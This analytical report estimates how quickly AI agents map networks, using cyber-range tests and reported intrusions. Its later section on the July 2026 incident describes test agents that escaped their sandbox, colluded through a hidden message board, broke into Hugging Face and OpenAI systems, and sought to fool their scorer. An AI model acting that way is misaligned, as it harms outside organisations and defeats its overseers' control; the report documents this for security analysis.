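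AISI's posts on The Last Ones report token counts but not elapsed times, so any figure in hours has to be estimated from the rate at which models used tokens in other tests. Two of those tests provide a rate. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens in 15.4 hours, or nearly 5 million an hour. In AgentCyberRange, GPT-5.5 used about 37 million tokens in 85 minutes, or about 26 million an hour, if the paper's usage figures are in millions of tokens, as seems likely. The rates differ more than fivefold, perhaps because the models spent different amounts of time waiting for their tools, or because the two groups count repeated text differently.

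At those rates, a run of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones would take between 4 and 21 hours. The first 10 million tokens, in which Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 steps, would take between 23 minutes and about two hours. On AISI's lower estimate, a human expert working at the average pace of the first 22 steps would need about 2 hours and 40 minutes for the same ten steps. The agent might therefore be anywhere from slightly faster to seven times faster than the expert. These estimates are rough and apply one model's pace to another, but they suggest that an agent can complete the opening steps of the attack in an hour or two at most, in a network of 20 machines.

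The ratio was much larger on a separate AISI task, which takes a human expert about 12 hours. GPT-5.5 completed it in about 10 minutes, roughly 72 times as fast. AISI reports that GPT-5.5 also succeeded on every attempt at five of the six tasks in its narrow test suite that were estimated to take a human more than eight hours, using no more than 2.5 million tokens each. At the rates above, 2.5 million tokens take between 6 and 32 minutes.

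The narrow suite is still a weak guide to discovery because its tasks give the agent everything it needs from the start. The agent doesn't have to find a machine, wait for one to answer or decide which of several hundred folders matters. It can also check its own work. The Decoder reports that AISI found extra computing helps most when agents can verify their results, for example by running code, and hardly at all when feedback is missing or late. An intruder exploring a network often gets no feedback, such as when part of the network doesn't answer.

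Token budgets also affect the comparison. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows with the time a human would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour and billions for a week. GPT-5.5's results show that individual tasks can take far fewer tokens than this pattern suggests. But AISI points out that a fixed budget still runs out on the longest tasks first. An agent that fails a long attack may therefore have only run out of tokens.

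### A live network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin et al., 2025) is the closest thing to a direct comparison of agents and people, and it used a real network. Ten professional testers, six existing AI agents and a new agent called ARTEMIS looked for security flaws in a university network of about 8,000 machines in 12 subnets. ARTEMIS found nine valid flaws and came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals.

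Lin and colleagues credit the agents with two advantages in discovery. The agents list machines and services systematically, and they can follow several leads at once, while a person usually has to follow them one at a time. But the agents raised more false alarms than the people did and struggled with programs that need a mouse and a screen. Some existing agents did worse than most of the professionals, so the software around a model can matter as much as the model.

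The contest counted flaws and didn't time how long anyone took to understand the network, but its size is still a useful check on the results from the ranges. At 22 to 39 seconds for each extra machine, a single agent would need two to four days to get through the contest's 8,000 machines. A sensible agent would instead list them all with ordinary software, as human intruders already do, and look closely at only a few. The time it took would depend on how well it chose those few, and Liu and colleagues found that agents are bad at choosing.

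### How ranges differ from real networks

The Last Ones has no active defenders, so an agent loses nothing by doing things that would set off an alarm. Zero Energy adds automated protection on its machines but has no security staff and no human or AI response to incidents. Agents' times in both ranges are therefore those of an intruder who doesn't mind being detected. AgentCyberRange comes closer to a defended network because some of its ranges include a simulated defender that reacts to suspicious activity.

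A failed attempt also does less to hinder the next one in a range. A run of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, and each new attempt starts with a clean network. Someone who can try ten times needs to succeed only once, so 3 in 10 is a very good rate. In a real company, traces of the first attempt would still be there during the second, and staff might have changed the passwords in between.

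The ranges described here with published machine counts have between 7 and about 50 machines. A surveying firm with forty staff could easily have more, counting printers and servers. The ranges are also less cluttered than most real networks. Zero Energy has no real users, no forgotten old equipment, no years of badly organised files and no cloud services, though AISI says most organisations rely on the cloud. Deciding what matters is therefore easier than in most offices. Agents seem to find this part of discovery hardest, and incident records don't show when it happens.

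An agent in The Last Ones also always has a route through the network, because AISI built one in. An intruder on a real network may spend days looking for a route that doesn't exist.

Other differences make the simulations harder for agents than a real attack would be. Real employees reuse passwords and write them down, and a simulated company without staff has fewer of these lapses to exploit. Many human intruders also start with high privileges, whereas the agents in Zero Energy had no account. Token limits hold agents back too, and Mythos Preview was still making progress on The Last Ones when it reached its limit.

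Simulated networks aren't always securely separated from the outside world. AISI is adding real-time monitoring and finer network controls to its tests after a July 2026 incident in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real software developers, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

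## How long real intrusions run by AI agents have taken

Since late 2025, AI developers and security companies have published a small number of cases in which people used AI agents to attack real targets. Unlike the simulated networks, most of these targets had staff, years of accumulated clutter and at least some monitoring. The cases are harder to compare than the tests because investigators measured time between different events, and some did not report a total time.

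### A state-linked campaign, September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Anthropic's model, Claude, against roughly 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

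The report gives no total time for any intrusion, but it gives ranges for two pieces of work. In the first, Claude studied a target from outside, got in and began exploring the internal services. This took Claude one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving. In the second, Claude already had working credentials. It spent two to six hours mapping a database, copying data out and sorting the results by intelligence value, and a person spent five to twenty minutes on the same job.

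The second range is more useful for estimating how long discovery takes, because sorting stolen data by value is part of finding where the valuable things are. Both ranges include other work, so they are upper limits on the time spent learning.

Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It based this on the group's use of Claude, which peaked at several operations per second and involved far more text input than output. People chose the targets and decided when to move from reconnaissance to attack, whether to use stolen credentials, and what data to keep.

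PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* notes that the 80 to 90% estimate met with scepticism. The estimate is hard to check, partly because Anthropic could see only what the group did through Claude, and it's unclear what the percentage measures. In the two examples, people supplied about 3 to 5% of the working time if the low ends of both ranges are compared with each other, and likewise the high ends. That is well below the 10 to 20% that Anthropic gives for the whole campaign. Choosing targets and persuading Claude that it was doing legitimate security testing may account for the difference.

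Claude also made things up. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries, so the group had to check its results. The intruders don't really know the network until someone has checked the agent's map, however quickly the agent produced it.

### Sixty-nine minutes, most of them idle

Clark (2026), in *AI agent at the wheel*, gives the most detailed public timeline of an AI agent's intrusion, which the security company Sysdig recorded on 10 May 2026. Clark says the whole intrusion took under one hour, and Alger (2026), in *AI Agent Conducted a Cyberattack on Its Own*, repeats the figure, but Clark's timestamps span almost 69 minutes.

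| Time (UTC) | What the intruder did |
|---|---|
| 18:23:44 | Connected to the first machine |
| 18:24:14 | Began collecting credentials |
| About 18:38 | Left the first machine |
| 19:26:31 | Used the credentials on the victim's cloud account |
| 19:30:30 | Logged in to a second machine |
| 19:31:53 | Listed the tables in an internal database |
| 19:32:01 | Copied a table of credentials |
| 19:32:23 | Made its last request, for the contents of six tables |

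The intruder was active for only about 21 of the 69 minutes. The other 48 were a pause, perhaps while the attacker moved the stolen credentials from one set of software to another. (Clark calls the pause four minutes long at one point, which the timestamps rule out.)

The end of the timeline is the closest thing in these cases to a measurement of an agent deciding what matters. Eight seconds after asking for a list of tables, the agent copied the one that held credentials. Clark thinks it guessed that this table existed, since nothing on the machine identified the application that used the database, but it may have read the name in the list it had just requested. Either way, the table was called "credential", which made the choice easy and the test weaker than one using a folder with an uninformative name like "Misc".

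Clark argues from the recorded commands that the intruder was an AI agent. The commands include a planning note in Chinese that translates as "See what else we can do". The intruder also formatted its results for another program to read and used details from one step's results in the next. The evidence is strongest for the final 113 seconds and weaker for the first session, which a person or an ordinary script could have run. Clark doesn't identify the victim, so the systems may have belonged to a company or been decoys.

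Sysdig has published a second case, from 29 May 2026, in which an agent escaped the container where it started. Plushcap's *Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane*, a summary of Sysdig's post, gives no elapsed time.

### Seventy-two hours in the cloud

Muncaster (2026), in *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target*, reports a case from the Israeli security company Sygnia in which a lone attacker spent 72 hours on an extortion attack against an organisation's cloud systems. Sygnia said the attack would otherwise have taken weeks. According to Elektrine's *Sygnia*, a short social-media summary, the 72 hours covered the time from first access to broad compromise of the cloud systems.

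The attacker used AI for four jobs at once: searching for credentials, creating ways to get back in, copying databases, and disabling services to show the victim what the attacker could do. Only the credential search is mainly discovery, and nobody has published separate times for the four jobs. Sygnia inferred the use of AI from the attacker's scripts, the structured reports left behind, and the amount of parallel activity. The victim had gaps in its monitoring, so the attacker may have met little resistance.

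### Ten hours, and a person in charge

The most widely repeated figure, less than ten hours, comes from Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' response team. *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* (Cruz, Bareil and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who used AI agents to carry out an intrusion in that time and then demanded a ransom. The attacker used more than 50 ATT&CK techniques.

The reported time apparently starts at the break-in. The first of the five stages was entering the network and mapping its internal services, and the last was taking over the victim's AI services for later use. Unit 42 didn't publish times for the individual stages, so the mapping could have taken ten minutes or five hours.

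*Zehn Stunden, fünf Agenten, kein Zero-Day* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German review of the report, points out that a person was in charge throughout. In Unit 42's diagram, the person sets the goals, judges which routes are worth following and restarts blocked tasks. Five kinds of agent do the work, and one of them sorts what the others find and works out what each credential opens. Agents in AgentCyberRange often lacked this kind of understanding. Giving the job to a separate agent may help, though a person was also there to correct it.

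Cornelißen also objects that the attribution to AI comes from the attacker, who told Unit 42 about it during the ransom negotiations. That is a fair reason for caution about how much the agents did, but Unit 42 also found its own evidence of AI use, including parallel requests to several AI models, structured notes that passed information between agents, and scripts that it judged to be AI-generated.

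The first version of Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* called the incident a ransomware attack. Unit 42 corrected this a day later, but Cornelißen found that several news outlets had kept the original description. The correction also affects the timing, because ransomware attacks are normally timed up to the moment the attacker starts encrypting files, and Unit 42 mentions no encryption.

The attacker had the agents write an 80-page audit of the victim's security and left it behind. The audit is probably the fullest account of what AI agents learned about a network during an intrusion, but Unit 42 hasn't published any of it. The agents also tried to plant hidden access in the victim's configuration files, but failed because a rule blocked unapproved changes to those files.

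### Thousands of credentials in six hours

The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) covers a case that Google's threat intelligence group described in September 2026, in which criminals used a team of AI agents to steal thousands of credentials. John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, called it "a mass exploitation campaign", which suggests that the agents broke into many places without exploring any of them for long. If so, the six-hour figure is evidence of how many victims agents can attack at once, but little evidence of how fast they learn a network. The article doesn't specify when the six hours began or how much of the work people did.

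### The November 2026 reviews

Individual cases become public because they are striking, often for their speed. Unit 42 published two wider reviews in November 2026 that include slow intrusions as well as fast ones.

Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) describes a campaign probably run by a single operator or a small group. According to EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026), the attackers ran 25 operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September and gained access or retrieved data at ten of them. Individual operations lasted from about 20 minutes to more than 50 hours.

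The agents kept logs of their own work, which are better evidence than an extortionist's claims. But Unit 42 couldn't match every operation to a target, so it isn't known whether the 20-minute operations succeeded or failed. People chose the targets and goals, sometimes supplied earlier research, and could step in at any time.

Thirteen of the 25 operations used GLM 5.2, the freely available model that kept up with the best models in the early steps of AISI's range but then stalled. So models some way behind the leading ones are already good enough for this kind of work, at least against organisations with weak passwords and other basic gaps.

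The second review, *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026), is more useful on timing because it measures time from the foothold. Dekel and Fakterman tracked campaigns in which attackers handed a compromised system over to an AI agent. Faisal (2026), in *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed*, reports more than ten such campaigns between July and September 2026. In each one, a person supplied the foothold and the objective, and the agent then explored, stole credentials and moved laterally.

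In one campaign, the agent took 140 minutes of activity, spread over two days, to go from the foothold to mapping the victim's cloud systems, website and databases. This is the closest any public case comes to timing discovery by an AI agent in a real organisation. The agent may not have understood everything it listed, and it may have spent some of the 140 minutes on other work.

Another campaign lasted 12 days and involved more than 8,000 commands. The 140-minute campaign had about 800 unique commands, an average of one every 10.5 seconds. At that pace, 8,000 commands would take about 23 hours, so the longer campaign's agent was probably idle for most of the 12 days, possibly waiting for its operator.

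Dekel and Fakterman also measured the gap between commands. The median was 23.9 seconds while a person was in control and 1.4 seconds once an agent took over. The Jerusalem Post's *AI cyberattacks are 1600% faster than humans, Palo Alto Networks reveals* combines this with the 140-minute campaign and describes 800 commands in that time as one every 1.4 seconds. At that rate there would have been 6,000 commands. A typical gap may well have been 1.4 seconds, but a few long ones took up much of the time, perhaps while the agent reasoned or waited for a result. (Repeated commands would bring the average down somewhat, since the 800 are only the unique ones.)

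An agent that issues commands faster than a person doesn't necessarily learn faster, because it may issue several commands where a person would issue one. In one campaign, an agent tried five ways in a row to gain higher permissions. Agents do seem able to pick out valuable data when it is clearly named. At an American hospitality and gaming company, an agent listed 20 cloud services across eight regions, saw the names of the storage areas and immediately went for payment and financial data.

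The agents put headings and comments throughout their scripts and, in more than half of the campaigns, left notes explaining their reasoning. Investigators can therefore be fairly confident that these were AI agents, but such a review might miss agents that left fewer of these traces.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Clock starts | Clock stops | Elapsed time | What the AI did | Main evidence |
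|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-linked campaign, September 2025 | Start of work on a target | First exploring inside | 1–4 hours, no total | 80–90% of tactical work, by Anthropic's estimate | Records of Claude use |
| Same campaign, database theft | Working credentials in hand | Stolen data sorted | 2–6 hours | Everything except review and approval | Records of Claude use |
| Sysdig, May 2026 | First connection | Last database request | 69 minutes | At least the final steps | Recorded commands |
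| Sygnia, reported July 2026 | First access | Broad compromise of cloud systems | About 72 hours | Four parallel jobs, share unknown | Scripts, reports and parallel activity |
| Unit 42 ransom case, reported September 2026 | Break-in | Apparently, takeover of AI services | Under 10 hours | Carried out the steps while a person made the main decisions | Attacker's statement and traces of AI use |
| Google, reported September 2026 | Unclear | Thousands of credentials stolen | Under 6 hours | Described as autonomous, no share given | Google's observations |
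| Unit 42, 25 operations, August–September 2026 | Start of each operation | End of each operation | 20 minutes to over 50 hours | Assigned tasks, with people choosing targets | Agents' own logs |
| Dekel and Fakterman, short campaign | Foothold supplied by a person | Cloud, website and databases mapped | 140 active minutes over two days | Most work after the foothold | Timed commands and notes in scripts |
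| Dekel and Fakterman, long campaign | Foothold supplied by a person | End of campaign | 12 days | Most work after the foothold | Timed commands and notes in scripts |

### Why ten hours isn't slower than 29 minutes

Human criminals in 2025 had an average breakout time, the time an intruder takes to reach a second system, of 29 minutes. The AI agents' ten hours also included searching source code, obtaining administrators' credentials and taking over cloud services, so the two figures don't show that the agents were slower. The agents must have reached a second system long before the ten hours were up, but Unit 42 hasn't published when.

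In the invented surveyors' office, the intruders broke out 35 minutes after gaining access on Monday morning and copied the confidential survey on Friday evening. An agent that gained access at the same moment and had the same breakout time, but finished the job in ten hours, would be done by seven o'clock on Monday evening, four days before the human intruders.

Breakout time alone is a misleading measure of the intruder's speed in Sysdig's case. The intruder first used the stolen credentials on another system almost 63 minutes after entry, more than twice the average breakout time for human intruders. But it finished copying the database just six minutes later. The total of 69 minutes would put it just inside the fastest quarter of the data thefts that Unit 42 investigated in 2025, which took up to 72 minutes. Without the 48-minute pause, the theft would have taken about 21 minutes.

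### How long people "would have" taken

No human team attacked the same network for comparison in any of these cases, so the statements about how long people would have needed are estimates. Most don't include an explanation of how they were made.

Unit 42 says the ten-hour intrusion would normally take human operators "around two weeks". In CyberScoop's *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power*, Sam Rubin, who leads the team, says "at least 10 days". These could be the same estimate, since two working weeks contain ten working days. The size of the speedup depends heavily on whether calendar or working time is meant, because two calendar weeks are 336 hours, about 34 times as long as the AI-run intrusion, while ten eight-hour working days are only eight times as long.

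The size of the human team matters too. Unit 42 compares the impact to a coordinated effort by several red teams, which are groups that companies hire to attack them as a test. But it doesn't specify whether the two weeks of work are for several teams or for one person, which would be far less labour.

Unit 42's caseload gives a much shorter baseline than two weeks. The median data theft in 2025 took two days, only about five times as long as the ten-hour case, and the fastest quarter of thefts were far quicker than the agents. Neither comparison is quite fair, because most thieves don't also take over the victim's source code, administrator credentials and cloud services. Two weeks might be right for a job that broad, but it is an experienced team's guess.

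Sygnia's figure of "weeks" has less support. Muncaster's account gives no basis for it. The 72 hours is longer than Unit 42's two-day median and close to the 79 hours that intruders in Sophos's cases typically took to steal data, so it is not fast compared with ordinary intrusions. The claim makes sense only if a lone attacker without AI would have needed weeks to do all four jobs, which is possible but untested.

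The choice of baseline year also changes how much faster an agent appears. Palo Alto Networks' *Unit 42 Develops Agentic AI Attack Framework* puts the average time to data theft at nine days in 2021 and two days in 2024, so an agent's speedup is four and a half times larger when measured against the 2021 figure. It also describes a simulated attack in which Unit 42 used AI at every stage and went from entry to data theft in 25 minutes. The company calls this a hundredfold increase in speed, but it is comparing a simulation with no waiting to real intrusions whose times include nights and weekends.

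Cases in which AI agents achieve little also get less attention. OODA Loop's *Chinese-Speaking Threat Actor Harnesses AI Models for Autonomous Cyberattacks* describes an attacker who used an AI agent to list targets and their weaknesses but did the confirmed damage manually. IT Brew quotes an assessment that the attacker got only "some basic data" from a couple of organisations.

### Microsoft's "days to minutes"

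Microsoft made the broadest claim of this kind in its *Digital Defense Report 2026*, dated 1 October. It warned that AI has cut three parts of an attack that come after entry from "days to minutes": finding credentials, lateral movement and exfiltration (Coker 2026, *Microsoft*). Microsoft also said that attackers were starting to move to fully autonomous attacks.

Coker's article gives no timings to support the claim. Its figures from the report cover how intruders got in and whom they attacked. For example, exploitation of public-facing applications rose from 15% of incidents in 2025 to 24% in 2026. That rise may reflect AI's help in finding flaws, but it doesn't show how long intruders took to do anything once they were inside.

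"Minutes" is plausible for individual steps. In Sysdig's case, the intruder took less than two minutes to explore the second machine and copy data from its database. "Days" is more doubtful, at least for lateral movement, because human intruders in 2024 already took less than an hour on average to move beyond the first machine. For data theft, "days" fits the 2025 median, but the fastest thefts took less time.

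## The timing of the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's models

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents chose the target themselves, unlike in most earlier cases, where a person chose it. This is the best-documented case of AI agents learning a real network, because OpenAI, Hugging Face and a team of outside researchers have all published reconstructions, some with times to the minute.

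The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use flaws in software. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), most of the activity came from an internal research model trained to be persistent and not intended for release. The rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that failed every run of AISI's Zero Energy range. OpenAI had switched off or reduced the safeguards that its customers' versions have so that it could measure the models' full capabilities. In its later experiments, the software and instructions from its products made attacks on surrounding systems rarer, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more. Those experiments don't show whether an agent that attacked anyway would learn its surroundings more slowly.

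### What the agents wanted

Many ExploitGym tasks may be impossible. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among those 198. Agents with an impossible task often started looking for a way to cheat.

Hugging Face concluded that the agents broke in to steal the test solutions, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Outside researchers Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) put more weight on another motive. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they read the agents' written reasoning and found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how an automated scorer would judge their work, so that they could fool it. (Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist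 at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.) Within hours of starting to share notes, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. They held back from submitting such answers because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them.

OpenAI wasn't running that check. If Wijk and colleagues are right about the motive, the agents searched Hugging Face's systems largely for clues about something that didn't exist. They therefore never reached a point where they had learned enough for their main objective, and the record gives times only for the steps they took along the way.

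### The sequence from 8 to 19 July

The times below come from OpenAI. A cluster is a group of machines that a company manages together, and a production system is one that runs the company's live services.

| Time (UTC) | What the agents had reached |
|---|---|
| 8 July, 00:06 | The public internet |
| 8 July, 16:01 | A shared place to leave each other messages |
| 9 July, 08:30 | A container that an outside cloud company's customer was running |
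| 10 July, 09:41 | 14 working credentials belonging to Hugging Face users |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Internal settings from a Hugging Face production system |
| 11 July, 16:07 | The ability to run commands on a Hugging Face production system |
| 11 July, 17:58 | Several production systems, and credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts |
| 11 July, 19:32 | A key to Hugging Face's private source code |
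| 12 July, early morning | Administrative access across several clusters |
| 12 July, 17:28 | A private test dataset, copied back to OpenAI's environment |
| 13 July, 00:50 | Private source code, copied out |
| 13 July, 08:46 | Administrator access to a shared software service at OpenAI |
| 19 July, 14:43 | 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's research systems |
| 19 July, 17:34 | The answer to one of their test tasks, solved in the intended way |

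The accounts differ on a few details. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of Hugging Face's technical report, puts the first commands in the outside container at 04:01 on 9 July, four and a half hours earlier than OpenAI's account does. Wijk and colleagues mention two working credentials on 10 July, not 14. Neither difference changes the order of events.

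On 10 July, agents asked for access to private datasets on Hugging Face. They got approval for a few, but other requests went unanswered. However quickly the agents sent requests, their progress depended partly on when people replied.

Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended the agents' runs, but they never found out why. The attack slowed down afterwards, so its later pace is weak evidence of how fast the full group could have kept learning.

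Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out on 13 July, and some of them misread what had happened. One received an error message, decided that the service was probably overloaded, and planned to wait for it to recover. Agents had been exploring the network for more than two days by then, but this one still had little idea what was monitoring it.

By then, according to noze, the agents had opened five datasets containing solutions to ExploitGym and a related test. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, a separate reconstruction from public evidence, adds that they searched the company's internal messages for information about their evaluation but found little that would help them fool a scorer.

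Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI linked it to its models on 20 July, a day after its staff stopped agents that were taking over parts of its research systems.

### Hugging Face's count of actions

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* counts 17,613 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July, a span of 107.8 hours. That is an average of about 163 actions an hour, or one every 22 seconds.

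The daily counts in noze's summary add up to exactly Hugging Face's total.

| Date | Actions | Average per hour | Main activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July (from 02:28) | 3,779 | 175 | Leaving the test environment and setting up a base outside |
| 10 July | 1,135 | 47 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 320 | Entering Hugging Face's systems and spreading |
| 12 July | 3,892 | 162 | Exploring the internal network and using stolen credentials |
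| 13 July (until 14:14) | 1,130 | 79 | Copying data out, trying to keep access, cleaning up |

The busiest day was Saturday, 11 July, with 44% of the actions, an average of one every 11 seconds. None of the accounts suggests that the agents chose the weekend deliberately.

The agents hadn't yet entered Hugging Face's internal systems on 10 July, so this was reconnaissance in ATT&CK's strict sense. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by skybrian-links, quotes Hugging Face's description of "roughly two and a half days inside our infrastructure". That fits a start at 04:38 on 11 July, when the agents first obtained internal settings, because their last action came 57.6 hours later. They did most of their discovery inside the network on 11 and 12 July, while also stealing credentials and moving between systems, and there is no separate count for discovery.

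In its summary, noze interprets the quiet second day as a slow search for a way in, after which everything ran "at machine speed". Wijk and colleagues' findings suggest a different explanation. Most of the agents they studied were busy on 10 July with other ways of fooling the scorer, and the few interested in Hugging Face were partly waiting for approvals. More agents also started on 10 and 11 July. The jump from 47 to 320 actions an hour therefore reflects how many agents were working on Hugging Face as well as how fast each worked.

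These rates are a poor measure of a single agent's speed. In the 140-minute campaign that Dekel and Fakterman tracked, one agent issued a new command every 10.5 seconds on average, slightly faster than Hugging Face's rate for its busiest day. Roughly 700 agents took part in the July attack, though, which averages only 25 recorded actions each. They must have taken far more, but Hugging Face counted only the actions it could recover from logs on an outside sandbox that the agents used.

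According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face reported that most of the recorded actions failed but that together they gradually allowed the agents to progress. A failed action can still teach an intruder something, such as which credential doesn't work, so an estimate of how fast the agents learned should include the failures. But it shouldn't count 320 actions in an hour as 320 discoveries.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company used AI agents to analyse the log and finished in hours what would usually take days. The start and end times of the attack probably don't depend much on that analysis, but its division into phases might.

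### From one process to several clusters

OpenAI says the agents went from running code in a single worker process to having administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours. If that period began with the first command, at 16:07 on 11 July, the agents had this access by about 05:00 on 12 July.

The agents gained some important access much sooner. By noze's times, they had full control of one machine at 19:53, less than four hours after that first command, and administrative access across several clusters at 22:43, after 6 hours and 36 minutes. OpenAI's 13 hours presumably also includes the time they took to gain deeper control over machines in other clusters early on 12 July. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) gives a third figure, 4 hours and 53 minutes from the foothold to full control of cluster machines. If that period ended with the machine at 19:53,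 it began at 15:00, before the first command in OpenAI's record.

The later stages were shorter because the agents got lucky. The access at 22:43 came from a shared account to which Hugging Face had mistakenly given far too many permissions. The agents still had to find the account's credential, but on a better-configured network that credential wouldn't have opened several clusters at once.

The models had also learned something about the network before they controlled any part of it. They had obtained internal settings eleven and a half hours before the first command, and at 15:17 they were studying how one of the clusters was set up. The 13 hours therefore reflect an intruder that started with some knowledge of the network.

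The timeline shows when the agents apparently recognised the value of something they had found, which intrusion records rarely do. At 19:32, about three and a half hours after the first command, they found the key to the private source code, which OpenAI's entry describes as "flagged for later use". They didn't list the code repositories until 22:59 the next day, more than 27 hours later. An investigator with only the record of the theft would have dated the agents' knowledge of the key more than a day too late.

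The network was larger than the simulated ones, which had at most about 50 visible machines. Around midnight on 11 July, an agent obtained a list of about 54 clusters and similar destinations, each of which could contain many machines. According to noze, the agents could reach 181 devices on the company's private network the next day. Nobody has published how many of those devices the agents examined.

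Many agents also worked in parallel during the 13 hours. Wijk and colleagues found that 533 agents were active on the message board during the main part of the attack, and that more than 90% of them took part in it. If 480 agents had all worked from the first command until the mass stop at 01:30, their combined time would have been about 4,500 hours. The true figure must be lower, since some joined late. A single agent might have needed far longer than 13 hours, or only a little longer if most of the others were repeating each other's work.

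### What later agents inherited

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other. It launched tens of thousands of them, and roughly 1,200 found a message board that other agents had improvised in a shared software service. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them later took part in the attack.

Three hours after the first message on the board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. It asked for the founder's notes, and the founder sent a file of findings. After reading the file, the new agent reasoned that it didn't need to check a piece of source code because the founder had already done so. It then spent much of its time assigning work to other agents.

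Sharing had a similar effect on the attack itself. Less than half an hour after the agents first obtained internal settings from Hugging Face, they had posted the credentials they found there on the board. The share of board members taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90%. Agents who arrived that afternoon could use credentials that others had spent days looking for, and the coordinators gave them specific parts of the network to work on. One assignment was to search for any connection between Hugging Face's systems and the programs in their test, and to report negative results too so that others wouldn't repeat the search. The agents who took it on found no connection.

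The agents also passed on mistakes. The founder told its successor that the scorer was strict about how an agent obtained its answer, and the successor organised hundreds of agents around that false belief. The successor also complained about duplicated effort, and the agents sometimes got in each other's way. Even so, Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even in a very long run.

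For these reasons, it is hard to say when to start measuring. Each row below gives the time from a possible starting point to 22:43 on 11 July, when the agents gained administrative access across several clusters.

| Clock starts | Time until administrative access |
|---|---|
| Agents reach the public internet | 95 hours |
| First action in Hugging Face's record | 68 hours |
| Agents find Hugging Face users' credentials | 37 hours |
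| Agents obtain internal settings | 18 hours |
| Agents run their first command inside | 6.6 hours |

The longest time is 14 times the shortest. The last row is closest to the usual meaning of a foothold, since the agents then controlled something inside Hugging Face's network for the first time. The users' credentials had only given them accounts on the public website. But most of the agents did not gain a foothold themselves. An agent that joined at 18:00 on 11 July, for example, started with a foothold and a partial map from other agents, so timing it from its first action would make it look impossibly fast.

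A single start time makes more sense for the agents as a group than for each agent, but even the group had learned something about its surroundings before 8 July. OpenAI dates the earliest known file that agents left in the shared service to 20 April, and the first message asking other agents for help to 12 May. The next day, an agent that couldn't find a file it needed searched Hugging Face's website, reasoning that its task might have come from there. By 26 May, 36 days after the earliest known file, agents had used the shared service to reach the internet.

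After an outage in early July, OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the messages. It restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again within about a day at most. Inherited knowledge may not account for all of this speed-up, because the models, tasks and numbers of agents had also changed. But erasing the messages did not undo the training of the main research model, which OpenAI had trained during the weeks when agents could use the earlier board. OpenAI's review found that training had rewarded some of this behaviour.

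Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI. The company set the dates and questions they could investigate and could redact anything not already public. The researchers couldn't run the main research model. The roughly 1,300 transcripts they received, many of them millions of tokens long, didn't include times for individual actions, so they reconstructed the times. They left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. It made mistakes that they didn't catch for some time, and they can't rule out that it misled them. About 7% of the transcripts contained results that agents had faked while testing ways to deceive the scorer.

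The main times are probably sound despite this. Wijk and colleagues' times for finding the credentials, obtaining the internal settings and running the first command are all within about ten minutes of OpenAI's, although the two sets aren't fully independent because both are based on OpenAI's data. The findings about motives and who directed whom are less reliable because they depend more heavily on the AI's interpretation.

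### Inside OpenAI's own systems

The agents also explored the systems of OpenAI, the laboratory that was testing them. OpenAI treats most of this activity as separate from the Hugging Face attack, and it is the closest public case to a model learning a laboratory's infrastructure. It began well before July. Agents gained administrator access to the shared software service on 26 June, and a monitoring tool detected scanning of the research network a day later.

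The agents' aims were as narrow inside OpenAI as outside it. From 9 July, some agents tried to replace a program in their test with one they controlled, which would have let them complete the task. They planted the substitute, but OpenAI found no sign that any system had run it.

On 13 July, agents regained administrator access to the rebuilt service at 08:46. By 09:16 they had a full inventory of its users, groups, permissions and licences. This 30-minute interval is an unusually clean measurement of how long discovery took inside a laboratory, though the agents obtained a ready-made list from one service.

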